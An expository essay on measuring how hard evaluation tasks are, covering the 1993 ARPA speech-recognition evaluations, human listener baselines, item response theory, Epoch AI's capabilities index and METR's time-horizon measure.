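Every laboratory in the evaluations run by the defence agency, by then called ARPA, had taken the same Resource Management test for several years, which made progress easy to see. But by the early 1990s many laboratories were working on noise, unfamiliar microphones or foreign accents, none of which the test included. A committee of researchers devised a solution, which Kubala, Bellegarda and colleagues describe in *The Hub and Spoke Paradigm for CSR Evaluation*. Every laboratory would take one common test, the hub, and could choose among side tests, the spokes, according to its interests.

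Eleven research groups took part in the first round in November 1993. The material was mostly *Wall Street Journal* text, and a typical test had ten people, half of them women, each reading 20 to 40 sentences. The round included a large hub test and a smaller one for groups whose computers could not handle the large vocabulary.

In the large hub test, each group ran its recognizer on the same recordings under two sets of rules. In the primary run, the group could use any training data and any language model, so the result showed the best it could do. In the contrast run, the organizers specified the acoustic training data, about 62 hours of speech, and supplied a 3-gram language model with 20,000 words and a perplexity of about 160. The recognizer also had to treat each sentence separately, without adapting to the speaker as it went along. The groups' contrast results could therefore differ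 only because of how well their recognizers modelled sound.

A group could also learn from comparing its own two runs. Makhoul and Schwartz report in *Robust Continuous Speech Recognition* that the company BBN had an error rate of 14.3% in the contrast run and 12.3% in the primary run, which used a larger vocabulary and grammar. A table that printed only the primary result for BBN and only the contrast result for a rival would have favored BBN by two percentage points.

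The organizers planned nine spokes, though nobody entered the one about adapting to a different newspaper. Most changed a single condition and required extra runs to isolate its effect. The spoke on unknown microphones is the clearest example. People read sentences into the standard microphone and one of ten others at the same time, and each group ran its recognizer with and without its method of compensating for the microphone. That gives four combinations:

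| | Unknown microphone | Standard microphone |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation on | the primary result | does compensation do harm when nobody needs it? |
| Compensation off | how bad is the problem? | the best one could hope for |

Ideally, the top left and top right error rates would be no higher than the bottom right one. The microphones recorded the same speech, so differences along a row come from the microphone alone.

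In another spoke, journalists dictated news stories that they composed on the spot. This changed several things at once, since the journalists chose their own topics and words. The organizers therefore had groups test their recognizer from the hub contrast run, unchanged, on the dictation. The difference between its two error rates shows how much harder the dictation was for that recognizer. This is a simple way to calibrate one test against another without a theory of what makes speech hard to recognize.

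A high error rate on spontaneous dictation doesn't identify the cause of the errors. BBN cut its error rate from 26% to 20% by doubling its vocabulary to 40,000 words and adding about 1,000 more from practice recordings of spontaneous dictation. A good part of what looked like the difficulty of spontaneous speech apparently came from words missing from the system's vocabulary.

These tests produced a long list of error rates, each reported with its condition. The organizers did not correct the scores or combine them into one. Kubala and colleagues warned that only the contrast runs of the two hub tests supported fair comparisons between groups. The spokes were for comparing a recognizer with itself, and each group chose its own settings, so a reader comparing groups might unknowingly compare a system using a 2-gram model with one using a 3-gram model.

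Moshier's *Statistical Assessment of Speech System Performance* collected rules of thumb intended to "normalize disparate experimental test results". Such rules are attractive because most published results come from uncoordinated tests. But the effect of noise varies too much between recognizers for one fixed correction to suit them all. In a 1994 test with car noise at 10 dB, recognizers without noise adaptation got more than 40% of the words wrong, while IBM's recognizer with adaptation got 12.8% wrong.

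Reporting results by condition makes them hard to use. NIST found it difficult to summarize the 1993 spokes, most of which had only one to three participants. Someone buying a recognizer for a noisy office would have found no overall winner, and quite possibly no result for the system they were considering.

NIST kept the basic approach for many years. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports a lowest error rate of 13.5% in the hub test, down from 16.2% a year earlier. In a spoke that limited computing time to less than ten times the recording's length, the lowest rate was 16.1%, so the gap between the two tests was about as large as the previous year's improvement. From 2002 to 2009, the evaluations listed on NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* page separated broadcast news, telephone conversations and meetings, and in 2005 they also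 distinguished conference rooms from lecture rooms.

### Human listeners as a reference

A human baseline, which is people's measured performance on the same tasks under stated conditions, is another way to describe a test's difficulty. Obtaining a good one takes some care.

Ebel and Picone (1995), in *Human Speech Recognition Performance on the 1994 CSR Spoke 10 Corpus*, gave human listeners the same car noise test on which IBM's recognizer had a 12.8% error rate. The test had 113 newspaper sentences spoken by ten people. Its designers recorded noise in a Nissan Maxima travelling at 62 miles an hour and mixed it into clean recordings at 22, 16 and 10 dB. Twelve college-educated native speakers of English typed what they heard. They could replay a whole sentence as often as they liked, but not part of one, and they could not see the sound wave. Each listener heard a given sentence at only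 one noise level, so they couldn't use a clean version to work out a noisy one. Three people heard each version of each sentence.

*Benchmarking Human Performance for Continuous Speech Recognition*, by Deshmukh, Duncan and colleagues, reports results for four ways of scoring the same typed transcripts. The "committee" is a majority vote among the three people who heard a sentence. The scores in the lower two rows exclude spelling mistakes, mainly in names.

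| | No added noise | 22 dB | 16 dB | 10 dB | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, as typed | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Committee, as typed | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Individuals, spelling corrected | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Committee, spelling corrected | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The noise made no clear difference to the listeners' error rate. Machines made roughly ten times as many errors as the listeners, and their errors increased with the noise. Ebel and Picone suspected that people would suddenly start to fail somewhere below 10 dB, but the test didn't include levels that low.

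For each of six collections of speech, Lippmann took the lowest error rates he could find for people and for machines. The table shows a selection of these rates and adds the ratio between the two.

| Task | Perplexity | People | Machines | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits (errors per string) | 10 | 0.009% | 0.72% | 80 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 26 | 1.6% | 5% | 3 |
| Resource Management with its grammar | 60 | 0.1% | 3.6% | 36 |
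| 1,000 words with no grammar | up to 1,000 | 2% | 17% | 8.5 |
| Business news, close-talking microphone | 45–160 | 0.4% | 6.6% | 17 |
| Business news, cheap microphone | 45–160 | 0.8% | 24% | 30 |
| Telephone conversation | 80–150 | 4% | 43% | 11 |

In the row without a grammar, people heard nonsense such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive", with the words drawn at random from a list of 1,000. They could hardly guess the next word, but they still got 98% of the words right. High perplexity hindered them much less than it hindered machines, and Lippmann concluded that the machines' main weakness was in recognizing individual sounds. Nobody could have learned this from the perplexity or the machines' error rates alone.

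Tests with human listeners also show whether the words can still be recovered from the recording, which perplexity does not measure. A recognizer may fail in car noise because the noise has drowned out the words or because the recognizer handles noise poorly. If people get 99% of the words right at 10 dB, the words are recoverable, and most of the machine's errors are due to the recognizer. A human error rate of 30% would have suggested a much harder test, on which a machine error rate of 35% would have been rather good.

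But human error rates are a poor substitute for stating the test conditions. By that measure, all four versions of the car noise test were equally difficult, but they clearly weren't for machines. We can use the human baseline to estimate roughly how well a recognizer could do, but not how hard it will be for a machine to reach that level.

One can also compare a machine with people who find the task difficult. *Preliminary Evaluation of Automated Speech Recognition Apps for the Hearing Impaired* evaluates speech apps with tests that audiologists use. In quiet, the apps did about as well as people with moderate hearing loss, and in noise about as well as people with cochlear implants. This comparison is probably more useful than a word error rate to someone deciding whether to rely on such an app. However, one comparison group of implant users excluded anyone who scored below 60%, so it may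 overstate how well the average implant user does.

### How much the baseline depends on the people

In the car noise experiment, going from the strictest to the most lenient scoring reduced the human error rate from 2.1% to 0.5%, a factor of four. The noise had almost no effect. Error rates for the twelve listeners ranged from 0.5% to 4.5% before spelling correction, and about a third of the errors came from inattention or from an oddity involving the phrase "the the". In the rare cases where all three listeners disagreed, the experimenters picked the version closest to the correct transcript, which a committee that didn't know the answer could not do.

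The other figures in Lippmann's table also have problems, most of which he points out himself. The 0.1% for Resource Management comes from a single listener who missed three words out of 2,561. For the letters, people heard continuous spelling and the machine heard isolated letters, so people had the harder task. Lippmann also used the best machine for each collection, so the machine column combines results from different systems, and no single system did that well on every collection.

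The comparison between recognizers and people also depends on which people take the test. In another study that Lippmann cites, native speakers of English had an error rate of 2.6% on *Wall Street Journal* sentences, while Dutch listeners had one of 7.4%. Three recognizers averaged 12.6% on the same sentences, about five times the native speakers' rate but less than twice the Dutch listeners' rate.

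As long as machines made ten times as many errors as people, none of this affected the conclusion. That changed in 2016, when Microsoft announced that its recognizer had reached human parity on telephone conversations. Microsoft had measured both the recognizer and human transcribers on a standard NIST test from 2000. In the Switchboard part of the test, strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in the CallHome part, people talk to friends and family. IBM then had different transcribers work on the same recordings and got quite different results.

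| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's human transcribers (2016) | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's recognizer (2016) | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's human transcribers (2017) | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's recognizer (2017) | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Microsoft's human baseline came from an ordinary professional transcription service, in which a second person checks the work of the first. IBM's came from the best of three transcribers, after a further quality check. On CallHome, Microsoft's recognizer made slightly fewer errors than people by Microsoft's baseline, but about 60% more by IBM's.

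I don't think either company measured the wrong thing.

Typical professional work and the best work people can produce are both reasonable standards, but anyone claiming parity has to say which one they mean.

The claim also depended on the choice of test. On Switchboard, the two human baselines were less than one percentage point apart, and both recognizers were close to both baselines. Switchboard was also easier than CallHome for a machine, because the usual training data included most of the speakers in its test recordings. On CallHome, IBM's recognizer made 1.5 times as many errors as IBM's transcribers.

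Success on these recordings did not carry over to others. VentureBeat's *Researchers find high error rates in commercial speech recognition systems* describes a later study by researchers from Johns Hopkins University, two Polish universities and the company Avaya. The researchers tested commercial recognizers on their own dataset and found error rates well above the best published rates.

### Speakers hidden in the average

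Fast speech was an unplanned source of difficulty in the 1993 hub test. Pallett and colleagues plotted the results of 11 systems for each of the ten speakers and found unusually high error rates for three speakers. These three spoke at 165 to 175 words a minute, and the other seven at about 115 to 145. Fast speakers tend to drop or blur sounds, and the training data may also have contained too little fast speech.

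With only ten speakers, a few fast talkers can change the difficulty of the whole test. Suppose a recognizer has an error rate of 10% on ordinary speakers and 25% on fast ones, and everyone says the same number of words. Its overall error rate is 14.5% if three of the ten speakers are fast, and 11.5% if only one is. The second figure is about a fifth lower, even though the recognizer is the same. Pallett and colleagues recommended larger test sets, which would make such an uneven draw less likely.

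Larger tests don't help measure how well a system recognizes kinds of speakers whom the organizers rarely or never record. BBN's baseline error rate for speakers with foreign accents was four times its rate for native speakers. The rules allowed 40 practice sentences for adapting to each speaker's voice, and this adaptation cut the errors by more than half. BBN could measure this only because the 1993 evaluation had a separate spoke for such speakers, whose first languages ranged from Japanese to British English. If one speaker in twenty had such an accent in an ordinary test, error rates of 10% for native speakers and 40% for accented speakers would average 11.5%, and the problem would go unnoticed.

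In the 1980s, researchers already recommended that testers control for speakers' age, sex and dialect. But these recommendations affect the results only if testers record enough speakers of each kind and report each group's error rates separately.

In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested commercial speech recognizers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on Black and white speakers in the United States. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap remained when they compared short phrases that both groups had said, so word choice could not explain it. Hung, Cardoso and colleagues extended this kind of work to Britain in *Biases and Speech-to-Text Efficacy for British English Varieties*, which looked at the social status of different varieties of English and at how individual speakers vary their speech.

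A difficulty adjustment can hide these gaps if it treats a dialect as a difficult condition. People who share the dialect may understand it easily, in which case the recognizer and its training data are at fault, and the test should show that failure. Reporting separate error rates for each group, preferably next to those of listeners who know the dialect, keeps the failure visible.

### What current rankings leave out

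Public rankings of speech recognizers now report much less about their tests than ARPA did in 1993. The Open ASR Leaderboard, hosted by Hugging Face, ranks recognizers by their average word error rate over several test sets and also lists their speed. The version its organizers described in 2025 had separate rankings for long recordings and for languages other than English, but it gave no perplexity or signal-to-noise ratio for the test sets.

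The leaderboard shows the error rate on each test set, including audiobooks, meetings, company earnings calls and speeches in the European Parliament. An informed reader can infer something about the conditions from the names of the test sets, so this is a coarse form of reporting by condition. But if a recognizer does worse on meetings than on audiobooks, the reader can't tell whether the cause is the microphones, the accents, people interrupting each other or the vocabulary. The overall average is also based on a mix of conditions that probably matches nobody's actual use.

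This is partly because recognizers changed. In the 1993 contrast runs, each laboratory replaced its own language model with the organizers', but many recent recognizers have no separate language model to replace. Fixing the training data has also become impractical. The 1993 rules allowed 62 hours of speech, while OpenAI trained its Whisper recognizer, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours. Few developers would retrain a system of that size for a fair comparison.

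This doesn't explain why the noise level disappeared, since it depends on the recording and not on how the recognizer works. The source of the recordings may be a better explanation. ARPA's organizers made their own recordings, so they knew the microphone and could set the noise level. Many newer test sets use existing audio, and whoever assembles them would have to estimate the conditions afterwards.

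Estimating them is quite feasible. *Automatic Speech Recognition of Conversational Speech in Individuals With Disordered Speech* examines 11 variables that might explain why recognizers do worse on conversation than on reading. The researchers used a computer to estimate the signal-to-noise ratio of each recording, the length of each utterance and the variety of its words. A speech therapist rated a sample from each speaker on a five-point scale for properties such as intelligibility and speaking rate. Perplexity can be calculated with an outside language model like the one Robertson and colleagues used.

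## Estimating difficulty from the results of many models

Speech researchers could measure the noise in a recording and calculate the perplexity of a text, but nobody has a comparable measure of difficulty for a chemistry question or a programming task. Evaluators can instead estimate difficulty from the results of many models on the same questions, because a question that strong models fail is probably harder than one that weak models pass. Item response theory is a method for calculating these estimates. It comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams.

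### From passes and failures to a scale

The method starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. In this small invented table, 1 is a pass and 0 is a failure.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model Q | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model R | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model S | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model T | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest version of the theory is the one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model. It gives each test-taker an ability *θ* and each item a difficulty *b*, and the probability of a pass depends only on the difference between them:

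P(pass) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ, called the logistic function, turns any number into a probability.

| Ability minus difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a pass | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by *e*, about 2.7.

A computer program looks for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed table most probable. For two items, one can do something similar by hand. Take the test-takers who pass exactly one of items *i* and *j*. The odds that they passed *i* and failed *j*, rather than the reverse, are

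e^(θ − b_i) / e^(θ − b_j) = e^(b_j − b_i)

The ability cancels out, so strong and weak models both provide evidence about the difference in difficulty between the two items. In the table, Q and S passed only item 2, and R passed only item 3. This 2-to-1 ratio gives an estimate that item 3 is harder by ln 2, or about 0.7. Three models are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation is the same with more. P passed both items and T failed both, so neither affects the result.

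Suppose model J passes 50% of a test whose items all have difficulty 2, and model K passes 73% of a test whose items all have difficulty 0. J's ability is 2 and K's is 1, so J is the stronger model even though its score is 23 points lower. The formula predicts that if they swapped tests, J would pass 88% and K would pass 27%.

When all models take the same test, the one-parameter model ranks them in the same order as their average scores. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared estimated ability with average score on Civil Comments, a set of online comments, and found a correlation of 0.99 and identical rankings. They use the theory mainly to save money. Once they know how difficult each question is, they can give each model the questions most informative about it and still compare models that answered different questions.

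The two-parameter model adds a discrimination *a* for each item, which describes how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker models:

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

A model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty passes it 88% of the time if the item's discrimination, *a*, is 2, but 62% if *a* is 0.5. An ambiguous question might have low discrimination because strong models misread it almost as often as weak ones.

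### What links two tests

The comparison of J and K took the difficulties 2 and 0 as given. But the formulas contain only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. This doesn't affect comparisons within one test. But if two tests share neither items nor test-takers, we can shift all the abilities and difficulties for one test without shifting those for the other. J's test could then have a difficulty of 2, 0 or −2, and the model would fit the data equally well if J's ability shifted by the same amount, so we couldn't tell from the results whether J or K was stronger.

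Running one model on both tests can link them. If model L passes 50% of K's test and 12% of J's, then J's test is two units harder. The organizers of the 1993 speech evaluations used the same idea by having laboratories run an unchanged recognizer on both the common test and the spontaneous dictation.

One shared model is enough only if both tests discriminate equally well. Suppose the items in J's test have a discrimination of 3 instead of 1. L's score of 12% then means that L's ability is only 0.67 units below the difficulty of that test, so J's ability is 0.67, and K, with an ability of 1, is the stronger model. L's two scores are consistent with either discrimination. A second shared model could show which is correct. If it passed 62% of K's test, it should pass 18% of J's test if the discrimination is 1, and 38% if it is 3. Linking two tests reliably therefore requires several shared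 models of different abilities.

Shared items can also link two tests, provided they are equally hard in both. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares versions of the same benchmarks in different languages, where an item may be harder in one language than in another. The same models took every version, but they couldn't be used to align the scales because a model may also be less able in one language than in another. The researchers instead anchored the scales on the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranks varied least between languages. They then tested whether each remaining item was still unusually hard or easy in a given language.

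When two tests share no items or models, an evaluator could assume that the two groups of test-takers are equally able on average. This is reasonable when an exam board assigns students to papers at random. It would be a bad assumption for AI because newer models tend to take newer tests, so it would hide their progress over older models.

Scores computed with the same formula may not be comparable if too few results connect them. Epoch AI, a research organization, publishes an index that compares models across benchmarks, and Anthropic has its own version. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes on the organization, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. The internal and public results overlap so little that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

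### Joining whole benchmarks

Many developers publish only a model's average score on a benchmark, so a table of individual passes and failures is often unavailable. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by treating each benchmark as a single item with a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope. The formula is the same as in the two-parameter model, but the slope now reflects how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are about equally hard, the slope is steep, because models go from failing most of them to passing most of them within a narrow range of capability.

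The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch ran some of the tests itself with a consistent setup. Other scores came from outside sources, which generally didn't use the same supporting software for every model. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, since such models do little to link the benchmarks.

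A program then found the values that minimized the squared errors, with a small penalty on large values. The scale can stretch as well as shift, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope gives the same predictions. To set the scale, the researchers gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

| Model | Estimated capability |
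|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 |
| o1, high effort | 2.28 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 2.65 |

The order agrees with most users' impressions, which is reassuring but a weak test. The fit to the scores is more informative. The average R² between predicted and actual scores, where 1 is a perfect fit, was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. These scores were used in the fit, so predictions for new results could be worse.

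The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The researchers also found a break in the trend in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. They treat such findings cautiously. When they ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

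Ho and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them and most scores lay on the flat bottom of the curve. The basic formula doesn't account for errors in a benchmark's answer key, which can cap the score below 100%, or for guessing, which can keep it well above 0%. The method also weights the evidence somewhat arbitrarily. If someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the fit would in effect count it twice, even though the models' answers were the same.

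### The Epoch Capabilities Index in late 2026

Epoch publishes continuously updated estimates as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks in the index. Epoch has since switched to a Bayesian model, partly to get better-justified uncertainty estimates (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The new version calculates a range of plausible values for each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

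Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect of the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at an index of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at an index of 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at an index of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

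ARC-AGI separates models near 145 more sharply, but WeirdML remains useful over a wider range.

The precision of an estimate also depends on where the score falls on the curve. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates the index value implied by a single score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. A score of 50% implies 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. The margin is wider at 95% because a large difference in capability changes the score very little near the top of the curve. This second margin is only a rough guide, since the calculation assumes constant noise, which according to the post works badly near 0% and 100%.

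Taken literally, a perfect score implies infinite capability, so Epoch replaces 100% with 99.9% before fitting. The choice of replacement value can affect the fit, because the natural logarithm of the odds is 6.9 at 99.9% and 9.2 at 99.99%. Tim H (2026) raised this problem in November in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

That month, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174. Given the slopes above, a model with that score should get about 90% on WeirdML and nearly 100% on ARC-AGI.

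Published values can also change. Claude Fable 5.1 had a value of 164 when Epoch reported on the newly released GPT-6 Astra, and 166 in the October newsletter by Mantell and Stewart (2026), also called *The Epoch Brief*. New results for Fable 5.1 could explain the change, but so could new results for other models. Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so a model's value can shift slightly when other models' results are added. An evaluator who wrote a fixed index value into a safety policy would therefore have to specify the edition of the index.

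A deeper objection is that the sizes of the gaps between models come from the assumed curve, as *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out. With the logistic function, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% as two. Other curves can fit benchmark results about as well. If the curve's shape can differ between benchmarks, the results determine only the order of the models.

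According to the essay, replacing the index values with ranks gives much the same picture of progress, with a correlation of about 0.97. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who only wants to know which model is better. But when models have taken different tests, even their order can depend on the curve. In the example with J and K, the raw scores show only that both beat L. To conclude that J is stronger than K, we have to compare the sizes of their leads over L, which come from different tests. The effect of the curve is large when models share few benchmarks and shrinks to almost nothing as they share more.

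The other concern in the essay is that designers write benchmarks to separate current models from those expected soon. A steady rise in the index may therefore partly reflect how designers choose new tests.

A high index value also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

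### Matching a benchmark to its target difficulty

A benchmark can mislead about a real job when its mix of easy and hard tasks differs from the job's. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, worked out how misleading it can be. They place every item on a line from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest), so a benchmark is a distribution of points on that line. The difficulty of the job's tasks is another distribution on the same line. A model's benchmark score is its average success rate over the first distribution, but the evaluator wants the average over the second.

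Their main result limits how far one model's lead over another on the benchmark can differ from its lead on the target:

|lead on benchmark − lead on target| ≤ L × W

*W* measures the mismatch as the average distance one would have to move the benchmark's items along the line to reproduce the target mix. *L* is the fastest rate at which one model's lead over the other changes with difficulty. If the lead on the target is larger than *L* × *W*, the benchmark must rank the two models correctly.

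Systems A and C from the earlier example have success rates of 90% and 95% on easy tasks and 40% and 20% on hard ones. If easy tasks have a difficulty of 0.25 and hard ones 0.75, A's lead rises from −5 to 20 percentage points over a distance of 0.5. If it rises steadily, *L* is 50 points per unit. If 20% of the benchmark's tasks are hard, against 80% in the real situation, matching the target means moving 60% of the tasks by 0.5, so *W* is 0.3. The bound is then 50 × 0.3 = 15 points. The distortion here equals the bound, since A and C tie on the benchmark and A leads by 15 points on the target.

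Evaluators seldom know *L*, which depends on the pair of models, and often don't know the target either. For an unknown target, Sun and colleagues propose a default that spreads its weight evenly over the whole line. They prove that this is the safest choice for someone who has no idea at which difficulties two models differ. The default doesn't describe any real situation, and they say that an evaluator who knows the intended use should choose a target to match it.

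They then used the one-parameter model to estimate the difficulty of the items in 25 popular benchmarks. For most of the benchmarks, they ran 12 language models of very different sizes, with up to 32 attempts per item. For tasks that require a model to act as an agent, they used published results from 15 to 66 models.

Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a mismatch of at least 0.10 with the even target. They included MATH-500 (0.164), the science test ScienceQA (0.178) and the medical test MedQA (0.157). These can still be good tests, but their averages give some levels of difficulty much more weight than others, usually without anyone having chosen those weights. Sun and colleagues rescaled each benchmark separately to run from 0 to 1, so a difficulty of 0.5 on one benchmark isn't necessarily the same as 0.5 on another. The mismatch figures therefore describe how difficulty is spread within each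 test and don't show which tests are harder.

Eight benchmarks had a gap of at least 0.10, a stretch of the line with no items. If a model improves only within such a gap, its score may not change. Sun and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no number of repeated runs will reveal an improvement no wider than the largest gap. Enough runs will reveal a wider improvement.

Some of these gaps come from having few items. The three benchmarks taken from the AIME mathematics competition have 30 questions each and largest gaps of 0.12 to 0.18. Thirty questions scattered at random would leave a largest gap of about 0.14 on average. The largest gap in the programming benchmark HumanEval, 0.165, is more surprising because its 164 items would leave a largest gap of about 0.035 by chance.

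Sun and colleagues also filled gaps by having a language model rewrite existing items to make them easier or harder. The researchers had to run their models on each new version to estimate its difficulty, and people checked the selected version. Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

### Difficult for which models?

A difficulty estimated this way describes how hard an item was for the models in the table. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested how far such estimates carry over to other models and to people. They fitted the one-parameter model separately to six datasets, using public leaderboard results from between 4,354 and 5,870 models per dataset. They then sorted the items into ten groups by difficulty and tested Qwen3 models, whose results had not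 been used in the estimates. The accuracy of these models fell consistently from the easiest group to the hardest.

The estimates agreed much less with measures of difficulty designed with people in mind. In these selected results, a correlation of 1 would mean that both measures rank the items in the same order.

| Dataset | Human-based measure | Rank correlation with model-based difficulty |
|---|---|---|
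| MATH (competition mathematics) | length of the answer | 0.56 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | number of reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| MATH | number of reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | length of the answer | −0.13 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | length of the answer | −0.28 |

The first two rows show the highest correlations found. School grade had little relation to model-based difficulty on MMLU-Pro. On ARC, a set of school science questions, even expert ratings of easy, medium or hard agreed only weakly with model-based difficulty.

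Kordi and colleagues conclude that what is hard for a language model differs from what people consider hard. This is probably true to some extent, but the evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest. Most of these are indirect measures of human difficulty. Answer length isn't a human error rate, and school grade mostly reflects when the curriculum covers a subject. The study also compares problems only within each dataset. People and models may disagree about which of two school mathematics problems is harder and still agree that both are easier than a research problem.

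Easy2Hard-Bench, an earlier project by Ding and others, reported better agreement between model-based difficulty estimates and human judgments. But according to Kordi and colleagues, Ding's group searched for the set of models whose difficulty rankings best matched the human ones. Some of that agreement therefore comes from the choice of models, and the estimates can depend a good deal on which models are used.

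Qwen3 is a fairly easy test of whether the difficulty estimates carry over, because it is another family of language models. A new kind of model could change which items are harder than others. For example, if models gained access to a calculator, long multiplications would become easy while logic puzzles stayed hard, and the old estimates would be wrong. An evaluator could detect this with the check used in the cross-language research, by aligning the scales of older and newer models on items whose order had stayed stable and then looking for items whose relative difficulty had changed.

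A single scale is also misleading when models have different strengths. Even in the two-parameter model, an AI model with higher ability has a higher predicted chance of success on every item. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes an extension that allows two models to each be better on different items. It places models and items on a kind of map, and the chance of a pass depends on the distance between the model and the item as well as on overall ability and difficulty.

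Epoch's results contain such cases. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that asks where a photograph was taken. Jaeho Lee of Epoch, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives separate values by subject:

| | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
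| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

Astra is ahead overall, but Fable is ahead in software engineering, so the overall figure is the wrong one for a reader worried about a particular skill. Safety benchmarks seem to fit a single scale even less well. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), one factor explained only 47% of the variance between models, and it took three to explain 77%.

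The general index included almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* added 34 and fit everything again. It also scales each subject's scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Readers can therefore use the cyber scores to compare two models, but not to tell whether hacking ability is growing faster than general ability.

### Items that nobody passes

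All five models in the small table at the beginning failed item 4, so we know only that it is hard for them. The formula fits better the higher the item's assumed difficulty, so the best estimate is infinity. For item 1, which every model passed, the best estimate is negative infinity. Statistical programs avoid infinite values by assuming in advance that extreme difficulties are unlikely, but their estimates for such items then come largely from that assumption. Testing more models would improve the estimate for item 4 only if some of them passed it.

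Perplexity doesn't have this weakness, because speech researchers can calculate it before testing any recognizer. It can also be read as a number of choices, whereas a difficulty of 2 doesn't show what makes an item hard.

The two approaches are connected in the *Wall Street Journal* experiment with four language models. Each additional bit of entropy multiplied the odds of an error by about 1.8, which is what the one-parameter formula gives if each bit adds 0.6 units of difficulty. But difficulty estimated from results reflects anything that makes test-takers fail, including causes nobody has thought to measure. It would have shown that telephone conversations were harder than newspaper text, whereas perplexity wrongly ranked newspaper text as harder.

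This method can estimate a task's difficulty only after models have attempted it. If no current model can pass the task, the method gives no useful estimate until one does.

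## Human working time as a measure of difficulty

Evaluators can measure a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, which may be possible even if no model can pass the task. In March 2025, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, introduced a measure based on this idea. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people take to complete tasks that the model has a predicted 50% chance of completing.

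The time horizon is measured in human working time, not the model's. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents (models that use tools and take many steps without help) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

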